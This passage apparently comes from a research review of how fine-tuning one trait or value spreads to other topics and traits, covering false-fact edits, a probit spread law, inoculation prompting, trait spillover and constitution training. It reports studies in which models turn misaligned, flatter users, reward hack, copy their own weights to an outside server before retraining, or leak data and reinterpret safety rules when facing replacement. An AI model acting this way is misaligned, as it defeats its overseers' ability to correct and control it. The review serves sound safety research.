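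Their second experiment comes closer, and it uses the sort of edit that earlier sections described. They took 12 recent events on which the model strongly favoured the true outcome, and implanted a false outcome in two ways. One dataset came from a model instructed to answer according to the false outcome and never to admit that it was false. The other came from a model that had received a coherent story about a world where the outcome was true. Neither instruction appeared in the training data. To measure what the fine-tuned model believed, the researchers applied a probe to true and false statements about the event and computed

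$$m = \frac{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average truth score and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores on unrelated statements. A high $m$ means that the true version survives inside the model.

Every model asserted the false outcome. Models with a higher $m$ were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, though a fact about Pluto caused more misalignment than its $m$ would predict. The coherent story produced less misalignment than the bare instruction for 11 of the 12 facts. It also produced less at the same level of surviving belief, so $m$ isn't the only factor. The two datasets also differ enough in wording for a simple word-counting classifier to separate them, so some of the effect could come from tone.

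The persona account easily explains this, because a person who keeps asserting what they believe to be false is a liar, and liars misbehave in other ways. A factual edit can therefore change a model's norms too, and how much it does so depends on how the edit is made. Slocum and colleagues found that a model uses a false fact more widely when it is trained on varied documents about a consistent world. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, a consistent world also made the false fact less harmful to the model's conduct. They tested only fine-tuning, but a weight edit that forces one new answer and leaves the surrounding knowledge alone might resemble the bare instruction more than the story.

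Screening the data would not have helped. A safety classifier and a model judging harm flagged at most 2.2% of each false-fact dataset, compared with 76% to 99% of each dataset of openly bad medical and financial advice. Persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that represent traits, responded to the falsehood but did not show which version would do more damage.

### Predicting the spread to new topics

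How far a trait spreads turns out to be fairly regular. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice on one topic or to be sycophantic on one topic. They varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, along with other settings, and measured how often each trained model showed the trait inside and outside the training topic. They found that

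$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the in-domain and out-of-domain rates, and $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit function, converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to move. For a given pair of topics, results from different models and settings fell close to one line. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variation.

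Most training choices moved a model along the line without changing the line itself. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, changing the amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the slope $\beta$ by at most 0.13. Such choices reduce the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait.

The choice of layers did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63. When they updated only the last three, it was 0.37. To see what the difference means, suppose that both lines have an intercept $\alpha$ of −1. This value is purely illustrative. If 80% of the medical answers are unsafe, the predicted rates for do-it-yourself advice are

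$$\Phi(-1 + 0.63 \times 0.84) \approx 32\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi(-1 + 0.37 \times 0.84) \approx 25\%.$$

With an intercept of 0, they would be 70% and 62%. The table keeps the intercept at −1 and varies the in-domain rate.

| Unsafe medical answers | Predicted unsafe do-it-yourself answers, slope 0.63 | Slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 9% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | 32% | 25% |
| 95% | 51% | 35% |

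A shallower slope therefore limits the spread only once the model has learned the trait well. Below 50%, if the intercepts are equal, the shallower slope predicts slightly more spread.

Real intercepts can differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also paired early-layer and late-layer runs whose in-domain rates of unsafe advice were within two percentage points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons on different topics, late-layer training gave less unsafe advice outside the training topic in 63% of cases, with a median difference of only 2 points. Among the 376 comparisons where both runs were unsafe at least half the time in-domain, late-layer training gave less in 94% of cases, with a median difference of 28 points. This gap is much bigger than any in the table, which suggests that the actual lines often differ in height as well as slope.

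Training deeper layers of the model generally gave a lower slope, though nobody knows why. Adding a steering vector to one layer at a time produced no such pattern, and steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers.

To test whether a line fitted to some models also predicts others, Mukherjee and colleagues left out each model in turn, fitted the line to the remaining four, and predicted the missing model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the missing model's own average. The median was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, and a typical error was about 10 percentage points. For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 tests scored below zero. The worst score was −6.81, for OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, partly because its rates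 on cooking hardly varied. The same model's slope from sports to medical advice was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The law gives a reasonable first estimate for a new model, but it requires measuring at least one pair of topics first, and a good fit across several models doesn't guarantee a good prediction for the next.

For sycophancy, however, the lines lay close to $p_{\text{out}} = p_{\text{in}}$, so a model that flattered users in 80% of legal conversations did so in about 80% of conversations on other topics. The choice of layers made almost no difference. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible pattern, in which models trained on one subject to be sycophantic or to invent facts showed those traits strongly on other subjects, while models trained to be evil showed that trait more weakly.

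Agreeing with people may be a more general habit than giving dangerous advice, which takes different knowledge in a kitchen than on a ski slope. The format of the prompts may also contribute. In the sycophancy examples that Mukherjee and colleagues print, users give a name and then state a mistaken belief. If the test questions on other topics share this format, the topics are more alike than they seem, and a model could learn to agree with anything in that format.

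This regularity doesn't seem peculiar to norms. Earlier research found the same kind of line for accuracy in classification tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and the slope again fell with the depth of the trained layers. But answering questions about a passage is a skill, not an implanted fact, so the most relevant comparison, the slope for a fact taught in one context and tested in others, is still missing.

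### Asking for the bad behaviour

The security-course control suggests a way to limit the spread on purpose, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, they add to the training examples a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. They leave the prompt out when they test the model.

Their simplest demonstration used mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits and used them in ordinary conversation. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, still often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capital letters instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

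For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) and the unpopular tastes. This greatly reduced the broad misalignment from all three, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The effect depended on the prompt's wording. On the insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked, but a closely matched prompt that left out the errors did not.

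Tan and colleagues think that the prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. The arithmetic of training supports this. If the model gives the next token of a training answer probability $p$, training pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1 - p$. The push is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 for one with a probability of 90%. When the prompt already makes malicious answers likely, the malice in them therefore changes the weights little.

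They tested the idea by first teaching a smaller model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. Marks and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of evidence. On their view, a model that writes bad code on request shows only that it follows instructions. Inoculation doesn't show which account is right, because a smaller gradient also means a smaller by-product.

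Researchers disagree about how much of the misalignment the method removes. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that a model may learn to behave in the trained way only when the training prompt is present, whatever that prompt says. Any fixed phrase would then seem to help, because the test leaves it out. Tan and colleagues found that a matched prompt without the errors, though just as fixed, did not prevent the misalignment, so the content clearly matters. However, their Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capitals less strongly, as the objection predicts.

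The misalignment can also return. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt as mild as "You write insecure code" still brought out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with inoculation and two other remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. The treated models could pass the standard questions but show the full range of misalignment when the context contained a trigger, and the triggers were hard to list in advance. A test that uses only neutral prompts will therefore understate how far a norm has spread. Prompts that resemble the training data are the most likely to reveal the rest.

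## How training one trait or value changes others

Mukherjee and colleagues could often predict from a straight line how far a trait spreads to new topics. A trait's effect on other traits is harder to predict. Hunter and colleagues studied these effects by raising 24 traits one at a time and measuring all 24 after each change.

### Raising one trait and measuring twenty-four

Some of the traits are kindly, such as agreeableness and caring about the user. Others are dark, such as spitefulness, narcissism and power-seeking, and some are neither, such as a taste for risk or claiming to be sentient. The experiments used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model with 9 billion parameters; Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the version without training as an assistant; and the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super. Hunter and colleagues raised each trait in up to four ways:

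- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait;
- eight example answers that show the trait, placed before the question;
- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 50 such answers;
- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each training question, another model scores how strongly each one shows the trait, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

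To measure a trait, they asked at least 100 test questions and had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100, ignoring answers that gave no evidence either way. The spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$, in model $M$ under method $E$, is the change in $B$'s average score when the method raises $A$:

$$S_{M,E}(A \to B) = z_B(M \text{ after raising } A \text{ with } E) - z_B(M).$$

The score $z_B$ is an average over the test questions $P_B$ on a stretched scale. If $s_p$ is the judge's score for the model's answer to question $p$, then

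$$z_B = \frac{1}{\sigma_B} \cdot \frac{1}{|P_B|}\sum_{p \in P_B} \ln\frac{s_p + 0.5}{100.5 - s_p},$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms across the original model and all the versions changed with that method. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale. Before dividing by $\sigma_B$, a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.40 and a rise from 90 to 100 as 3.15. A spillover of +1 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points.

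If the test for one trait also measured another, the two would seem to move together in any model. To prevent this, Hunter and colleagues wrote two reference answers to every question, one high and one low in the trait, and scored each answer on all the other traits. They removed questions whose answers differed strongly on more than one other trait, had a model rewrite them, and added new questions where needed. A question whose answers differed strongly on just one other trait could still pass. The high answers to the 50 training questions are also the training data for SFT, so SFT could train that other trait directly.

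In a typical run, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the trait being raised (median ratio 0.27). The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for each method, each type of model, and runs that lowered a trait. Runs that changed the trained trait more also changed the others more. But the average change in the other traits ignores direction, so random variation increases it, and Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

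### Predicting the side effects

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways to forecast how SFT on trait $A$ would change trait $B$. They scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured changes, which is 1 if the forecast puts all the changes in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

| Forecast of the change in $B$ after SFT on $A$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
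| The same change in the other two models | 0.71 |
| The change in $B$ when a system prompt asks for $A$ | 0.58 |
| The average change in $B$ after SFT on the other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| The change in $B$ after GRPO on $A$ | 0.42 |
| A prediction by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| The change in $B$ after SFT on neutral data | 0.34 |
| The correlation between the matching traits in humans | 0.32 |
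| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The change in $A$ after SFT on $B$ (symmetry) | 0.18 |

The best forecast works only if someone has already run the same experiment on other models. It may also be less accurate for an unrelated model, because two of the three models are versions of Qwen3.5-9B and all three trained on the same text. Using a system prompt takes much less compute and did fairly well. Example answers in the prompt predicted the effects of SFT well in the base model (0.67) but poorly in its chat version (0.16).

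Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast how traits would change, showing it the test questions and scoring rules but not the results. Telling it to reason from various theories, including the persona account, did not clearly improve its forecasts. When predicting whether a trait would rise, fall or stay the same, the best version of Claude was right 64% of the time, and the models predicting their own changes were right 60% of the time.

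The forecast from drift doesn't take into account which trait was trained, yet it did better than the forecasts from Claude and human psychology. Much of what looks like one trait affecting another would therefore have happened after training on almost any trait. The correlations in the table include drift, so they don't show how well each method predicts the changes specific to the trained trait.

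### Drift

Hunter and colleagues estimated drift in two ways. The first was to average the changes in a trait over all the runs that targeted a different trait:

$$D_{M,E}(B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{A \neq B}\; S_{M,E}(A \to B).$$

The second was a control, in which they trained three copies of each model on datasets built like the others but designed to bring out "nothing in particular". Here are three of the largest shifts in the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B.

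| Trait | Average after SFT on other traits | After SFT on neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The two estimates agree on direction here, and their correlation across all traits and models was 0.46. In this model, neutral training moved traits about half as far as spillover typically did.

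The first estimate depends on which traits are in the study. Several are malevolent, and training on one of them, spitefulness, raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 on average. SFT failed to raise agreeableness, honesty-humility, or caring about users or animals in this model, so the average excludes those runs. A study with more successful runs on kind traits might have found less drift towards unkindness. The neutral datasets are the better control because they avoid this problem.

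One likely cause of drift is that fine-tuning partly undoes a model's training as an assistant. Across the 24 traits, the chat model's drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the chat model and its base version. The correlation was still 0.72 after controlling for each trait's starting level, so a general pull towards the middle of the scale doesn't fully explain it.

The model that writes the training data can also cause drift. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that three models wrote without being told to show any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The effect was strong for Qwen3-8B ($r = 0.90$) and clear for GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but no more than chance would explain for a Nemotron model (0.38).

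Drift can also be irregular. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models' preferences for particular animals during training on data that was not meant to teach any preference. Some preferences rose, some fell, and some spiked and then returned towards their starting level. Preferences that were stronger at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. Subtracting the result of a neutral run removes only the consistent part of drift, so repeated runs are needed to average out the rest.

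Drift is also visible in activations. In another early experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait, and measured how each copy's average activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts. One shared direction made up about half the length of each shift. Every pair of shifts pointed at least slightly the same way, even when the two traits were opposites in behaviour. After the researchers removed the shared direction, the shifts for opposite traits were still no more opposed than those for random pairs. Training a model to be kinder therefore does not simply reverse the internal change produced by training it to be greedier.

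### Three groups of traits

Hunter and colleagues also looked for groups of traits that rise and fall together. They used factor analysis, a method psychologists apply to personality questionnaires, and treated each changed model as if it were a person. The method describes the score $x_B$ on each trait as a mixture of a few hidden factors $f_k$:

$$x_B \approx \lambda_{B1} f_1 + \lambda_{B2} f_2 + \lambda_{B3} f_3.$$

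The loading $\lambda_{Bk}$ measures how strongly trait $B$ is associated with factor $k$. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance in 19 of the traits.

- The first combines narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking with sycophancy and, more weakly, claiming sentience and acquiring resources.
- The second sets agreeableness and care for users and animals against punitiveness, spitefulness and neuroticism.
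- The third combines honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

Almost the same factors appeared in all three models, but their number is less certain. A standard test supported three factors in the two Qwen models and four in Nemotron, but only one or two when the analysis used just the SFT runs that raised a trait.

Some of these effects resemble patterns in human personality, but there are large exceptions. Training a model to be more certain of its positions lowered agreeableness by 2.2, although the forecast from human psychology was about zero. Training honesty-humility reduced narcissism by 0.59, close to the forecast, but training narcissism barely changed honesty-humility. Self-preservation belonged to none of the three factors, and human correlations did not help predict it.

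### Different training, different side effects

In the strongest version of the persona account, training selects a character, so a narcissistic character should bring much the same other traits whether the model learned from examples (SFT) or from rewards (GRPO). But the side effects of SFT and GRPO on the same model had a correlation of only 0.42, while the side effects of SFT on different models had a correlation of 0.71. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is partly right but leaves much of the spillover unexplained.

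The difference could fit the account. Fifty written answers show a tone, a vocabulary and an attitude as well as the trait, so they may be evidence for a different character than a reward for the trait alone would be. But this makes the account harder to use for prediction, because the character then depends on details of the data that nobody meant to teach.

The symmetry test suggests a more mechanical difference. Under GRPO, the effect of $B$ on $A$ predicted the effect of $A$ on $B$ fairly well (0.56), while under SFT it hardly did (0.18). This could follow from what each method optimises. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the model's scores on the two traits, and let $\ell_A$ be the log-probability of the written answers that show trait $A$. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in $B$ is approximately

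$$\eta\,\nabla s_A \cdot \nabla s_B \ \text{ under GRPO} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\,\nabla \ell_A \cdot \nabla s_B \ \text{ under SFT}.$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the first expression unchanged but turns the second into $\eta\,\nabla \ell_B \cdot \nabla s_A$, which can be quite different. Hunter and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it is exact only for small steps.

Another possible difference is that GRPO trains on the model's own answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that such methods learn a new task while staying closer to the original model, and that models which stay closer forget less. This could make GRPO's side effects different from SFT's, but it doesn't seem to have made them much smaller relative to the intended change, since the ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for both methods.

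### Harmless traits that raise harmful ones

Some traits that sound harmless raised harmful ones in all three models. The table gives the largest effects of SFT, averaged over the models.

| Trained trait | Trait that rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Complying with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Taste for risk | Complying with harmful requests | +0.65 |
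| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

The harmful requests in the test are for help harming, sabotaging or retaliating against a particular person or group. Cooperation training also lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, which doesn't fit the possible explanation that the model became more obliging and cooperated with whoever was asking.

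Drift may account for much of the effect. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, SFT on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, and SFT on neutral data raised it by 0.15. If the other models drifted by similar amounts, the part specific to cooperation would be between 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.84. The same model's care for the user fell by 0.99 when averaged across training targets, so the drop of 0.52 after cooperation training may have nothing to do with cooperation. These effects are also the largest of hundreds of combinations, each based on one run per model, so a repeat would probably find smaller ones.

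The link between claiming sentience and self-preservation has some independent support. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chua and colleagues, *The Consciousness Cluster*. Fine-tuning models to claim consciousness changed their stated preferences on other matters, including sadness about being shut down, a desire for memory and opposition to monitoring. The effects were weaker in open models.

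*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) taught models descriptions of themselves that contained no preferences or goals. Some of the models became more likely to approve of copying themselves and to reject modifications to whatever they identified with. The test used multiple-choice scenarios, so it did not show whether the models would act this way.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa did test actions, though they trained models to make a different claim, that they were artificial general intelligence (AGI). They then gave the models tools and had another model try to draw out bad behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored 5.35 on a combined measure of concerning behaviour, against 3.90 for a control trained to say that it was not AGI. In both runs of one scenario, the model sent its own weights to an outside server after it learned that it was about to be retrained. Neither the control nor the original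 model did this. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored almost the same as the control. Each model produced only 20 transcripts.

A reader of their post objected that such training might teach arrogance or dishonesty, which would then cause the bad behaviour. One reply in the post's defence was that arrogance may be part of claiming to be AGI. The factor analysis by Hunter and colleagues supports a link, since claiming superintelligence and narcissism had almost identical loadings on the first factor. It gives less support for one between sentience and self-preservation, because self-preservation had almost no loading on that factor.

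It is also unclear whether this spillover is leakage. If a model really had feelings, it might have reason to care about being shut down, so a stronger wish to survive could follow from the claim that it has them. A developer who wanted to change only how a model talks about consciousness would still regard that stronger wish as a harmful side effect.

### Fifteen values taught through preferences

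Developers often train models on preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used this kind of training to teach 15 values, including empathy, honesty, creativity, privacy, deception and violence. They tested three base models and five models further trained as assistants, all with 8 to 13 billion parameters.

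Instead of writing new examples, they took four existing preference datasets and had a model list the values in every answer. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it and treated that answer as the preferred one. They then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

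Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the other answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from $\pi_0$.

Arora and colleagues then tested which values the models expressed by giving them 6,360 writing tasks on political subjects. The table shows how often the target value appeared, as the range of averages across models.

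| | Unchanged | System prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 1–2% | 1–2% | 5–11% | 19–27% |
| Models trained as assistants | 3% | 16–54% | 4–5% | 22–56% |

In the assistant models, training alone barely raised the target value, and most of the increase came from the prompt. The results below all come from models that were both trained and prompted, so in assistants they may be mostly due to the prompt rather than the training.

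Related values tended to appear together. Models trained and prompted for creativity also expressed innovation, empathy went with understanding, justice with fairness, and honesty with respect and transparency. Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, so the model that labels the values may be labeling the same thing twice.

Arora and colleagues also report that pushing a model toward one value can bring out contrasting ones. The clearest cases are assistants trained and prompted for deception, which most often expressed transparency, accountability, understanding, respect and justice. After training for violence, the most common values were respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice and empathy. But these lists rank values by how often they appeared, not by how much they increased. Averaged over all the models, deception appeared in under 10% of answers and violence in under 4%. The simplest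 explanation is that the assistants mostly failed to take on deception or violence and kept expressing their usual values. Base models trained for deception, however, did express it more than any other value.

#### Safety and flattery

When given 500 harmful instructions, models refused more often after training for values such as empathy, honesty, legality and privacy, and less often after training for violence or deception. Surprisingly, training for creativity reduced refusals more than training for violence or deception did, perhaps because a creative answer has to attempt the task.

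Training a model for any of the 15 values made it show more empathy and validate users' feelings and opinions more. Arora and colleagues found this using a test of 14 human-like behaviours, from claiming a body to expressing emotions. In one Mistral model, training for open-mindedness increased expressions of empathy and emotion the most, while training for humour led to claims of having a physical form.

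They interpret the extra validation as sycophancy, but this test measured whether the model told users that their feelings make sense, which is different from agreeing with their mistakes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested agreement more directly. Warmth training increased wrong answers, and the increase was larger when the question included a user's belief.

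An effect that appears with all 15 values can't be attributed to any one of them. It could come from DPO, from the style of the four datasets, or from a system prompt that asks for any personal quality. Arora and colleagues compared each model with the unchanged original, but a neutral control like the one Hunter and colleagues used would have let them measure how much of the increase was drift.

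### Training text shows several traits at once

The main confound in both studies is that natural text never shows one trait alone. An honest answer to a worried patient may also be kind, cautious and formal, and a model trained on it can learn any of these traits. If kindness rises after honesty training, the two traits may be linked inside the model, or the examples may have taught both. Hunter and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the two possibilities.

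The preferred training answers in Arora and colleagues' study were each meant to show one value, but they seem to have shown several. When the researchers asked two stronger models to check which of the 15 values appeared, the models found an average of 5.3 and 4.7 per answer. Human annotators found the intended value in an average of 77% of the answers they checked, but in only 38% of those for empathy, possibly because people expect every chatbot to sound empathetic and don't count it.

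The two studies of empathy and warmth also found different effects on accuracy, possibly because they trained on different kinds of text. Arora and colleagues found almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, while the earlier warmth study found that models became less accurate. The warmth study trained models on answers that a model had rewritten to sound warmer. Arora and colleagues suggest that their data avoided the damage because its creators designed it to make models better at following instructions and answering questions.

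GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, uses no example answers. Its side effects still had a correlation of 0.63 between models, so shared training text can't explain all of the agreement. But the models did share the training questions and the judge, and if the judge gave higher honesty scores to kind answers, training for honesty would also make the models kinder.

#### Holding the other values still

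Another approach is to teach a model one value while trying to keep the others fixed. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rate, from 1 to 6, how much each statement motivated them. They then fine-tuned each model to rate every statement about one value as 1 and keep its original ratings for the rest.

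On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points on average. The side effects were 7% to 23% as large as the intended change. This is less than the quarter that Hunter and colleagues found, but the studies used different scales, and this training directly taught the models to keep their other ratings the same in this format.

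When the models' ratings of a value fell, their moral judgements usually shifted too. Nie and colleagues gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, then measured whether the models gave more probability to the verdict expected from someone who cared less about the target value. They did so in all three models for five of the seven values with enough posts, but in none of them for conformity, even though the conformity ratings had fallen.

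How far a value spreads can depend on the wording of the statements that express it. Most of the conformity statements were about restraint, such as following rules, while statements about other values more often described actions. When Nie and colleagues rewrote the conformity statements to describe actions, the judgements moved in the expected direction in all three models. Rewriting the statements for three other values in terms of restraint weakened their effects.

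A model's behaviour elsewhere may also change even if its survey ratings don't. Nie and colleagues put the models in text-based games that reward players for reaching goals and record their ethical violations. Models that valued achievement less scored fewer points, as expected, and committed fewer violations, although the reduction in violations was small in two of the three models. Violations can help players win these games, so a model that cares less about winning could commit fewer of them without valuing good behaviour more.

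#### Training many good traits together

Text that shows several traits at once may help a developer who wants a model to improve on many of them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained an OpenAI model on realistic conversations with rewards for 15 beneficial traits, such as honesty, fairness, caution and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. To control for drift, they trained a second model for just as long on ordinary data alone.

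The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and helpfulness, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. In another experiment, the added conversations were all about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. It avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the control. On a test of general misalignment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

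These gains show that good behaviour can spread well beyond the subject of its training, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. They are weaker evidence about how one trait affects another, because the health conversations could reward honesty and caution directly. A more honest answer about code may therefore be the same trait on a new topic. Separating spread across topics from spread across traits would require training on each of the 15 traits alone and comparing the results with the same control.

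## Teaching values with reasons: constitutions and character training

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one value, so a model trained only on examples may learn a different value from the one its developer intended. Developers can also write the reason for the behaviour in a constitution or model spec and train the model on that document. If models adopt the stated reason, a developer could use it to choose how far and in which direction a norm spreads.

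### The same cheeses, two values

Li and colleagues tested this idea with their ambiguous cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The experiment had four steps:

1. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences. One based them on valuing things that are affordable and easy to get, and the other on valuing American culture.
2. They generated documents discussing each spec and trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on each set.
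3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed the cheese preferences.
4. They tested both copies on subjects outside the conversations.

The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. They helped determine which other preferences and opinions each copy acquired along with a taste for cream cheese.

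However, documents in praise of affordable things might make a model favour cheap clothes even if it never saw a conversation about cheese. The stated reason directs the spread of the cheese preferences only if the documents and the conversations do more together than they do separately. Li and colleagues report that models trained on the documents without the conversations showed the values less. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, without all of the original data and scoring code, and calculated the extra effect of the combination:

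$$\big[T(D, C) - T(D)\big] - \big[T(C) - T(\text{neither})\big].$$

Here $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, $D$ stands for the documents, and $C$ stands for the cheese conversations. An asterisk marks effects that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | +0.16* |
| Gemma | +0.12* | +0.04* (barely) |
| OLMo | −0.01 | +0.09* |
| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
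| Mistral Nemo | +0.20* | +0.01 |
| Granite | +0.08* | +0.06* |

The number can be positive even when the cheese conversations weakened the value. In OLMo, they weakened pro-American views both in the model trained on the American documents and in the one that wasn't, and the result is positive only because the drop was smaller in the first. Each condition also had only one training run. The documents clearly change values by themselves, but the evidence that they also change what a model learns from examples is weaker and varies from model to model.

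### An agent about to be replaced

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Their spec for this experiment explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single questions and answers in which the model had no tools and nothing at stake.

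| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 68% | 54% |
| Spec-following answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then the same kind of answers | 5% | 7% |

The documents made fine-tuning on the answers more effective, but more answers could partly replace the documents. When Li and colleagues increased the number of answers to as many as 80,000, Qwen3 came close to zero without any documents.

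Baines and colleagues reproduced the main results and then replaced some of the answers with ones that violated the spec. With 2% of the answers replaced, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents. At 20%, Qwen2.5's rate was 67%, about what it had been before any training on the spec, although a model not trained on the documents still had a higher rate at every share tested. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the answers violated the spec.

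### Rules, reasons and subrules

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment on whether to give a model broad principles or detailed rules. Kundu and colleagues gave models either a fairly detailed constitution or one general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The general principle worked surprisingly well, but specific principles gave finer control over the behaviour they named. A model has to infer what "good for humanity" means from its earlier training, so which behaviours such a principle affects depends partly on text the developer didn't choose.

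Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third instead divided each rule into many subrules, adding about as much text as the second. The amount of training was the same for all three.

Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email test. They differed more in how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify doing harm, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse.

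| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This may be because a subrule blocks a misreading only in the cases it names, while a reason counts against any reading that defeats the rule's purpose. But the advantage of reasons applies to only one kind of failure. The comparison also doesn't support the idea that detailed rules fail to generalise, since adding them helped in situations outside the training examples.

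### Answers that explain themselves

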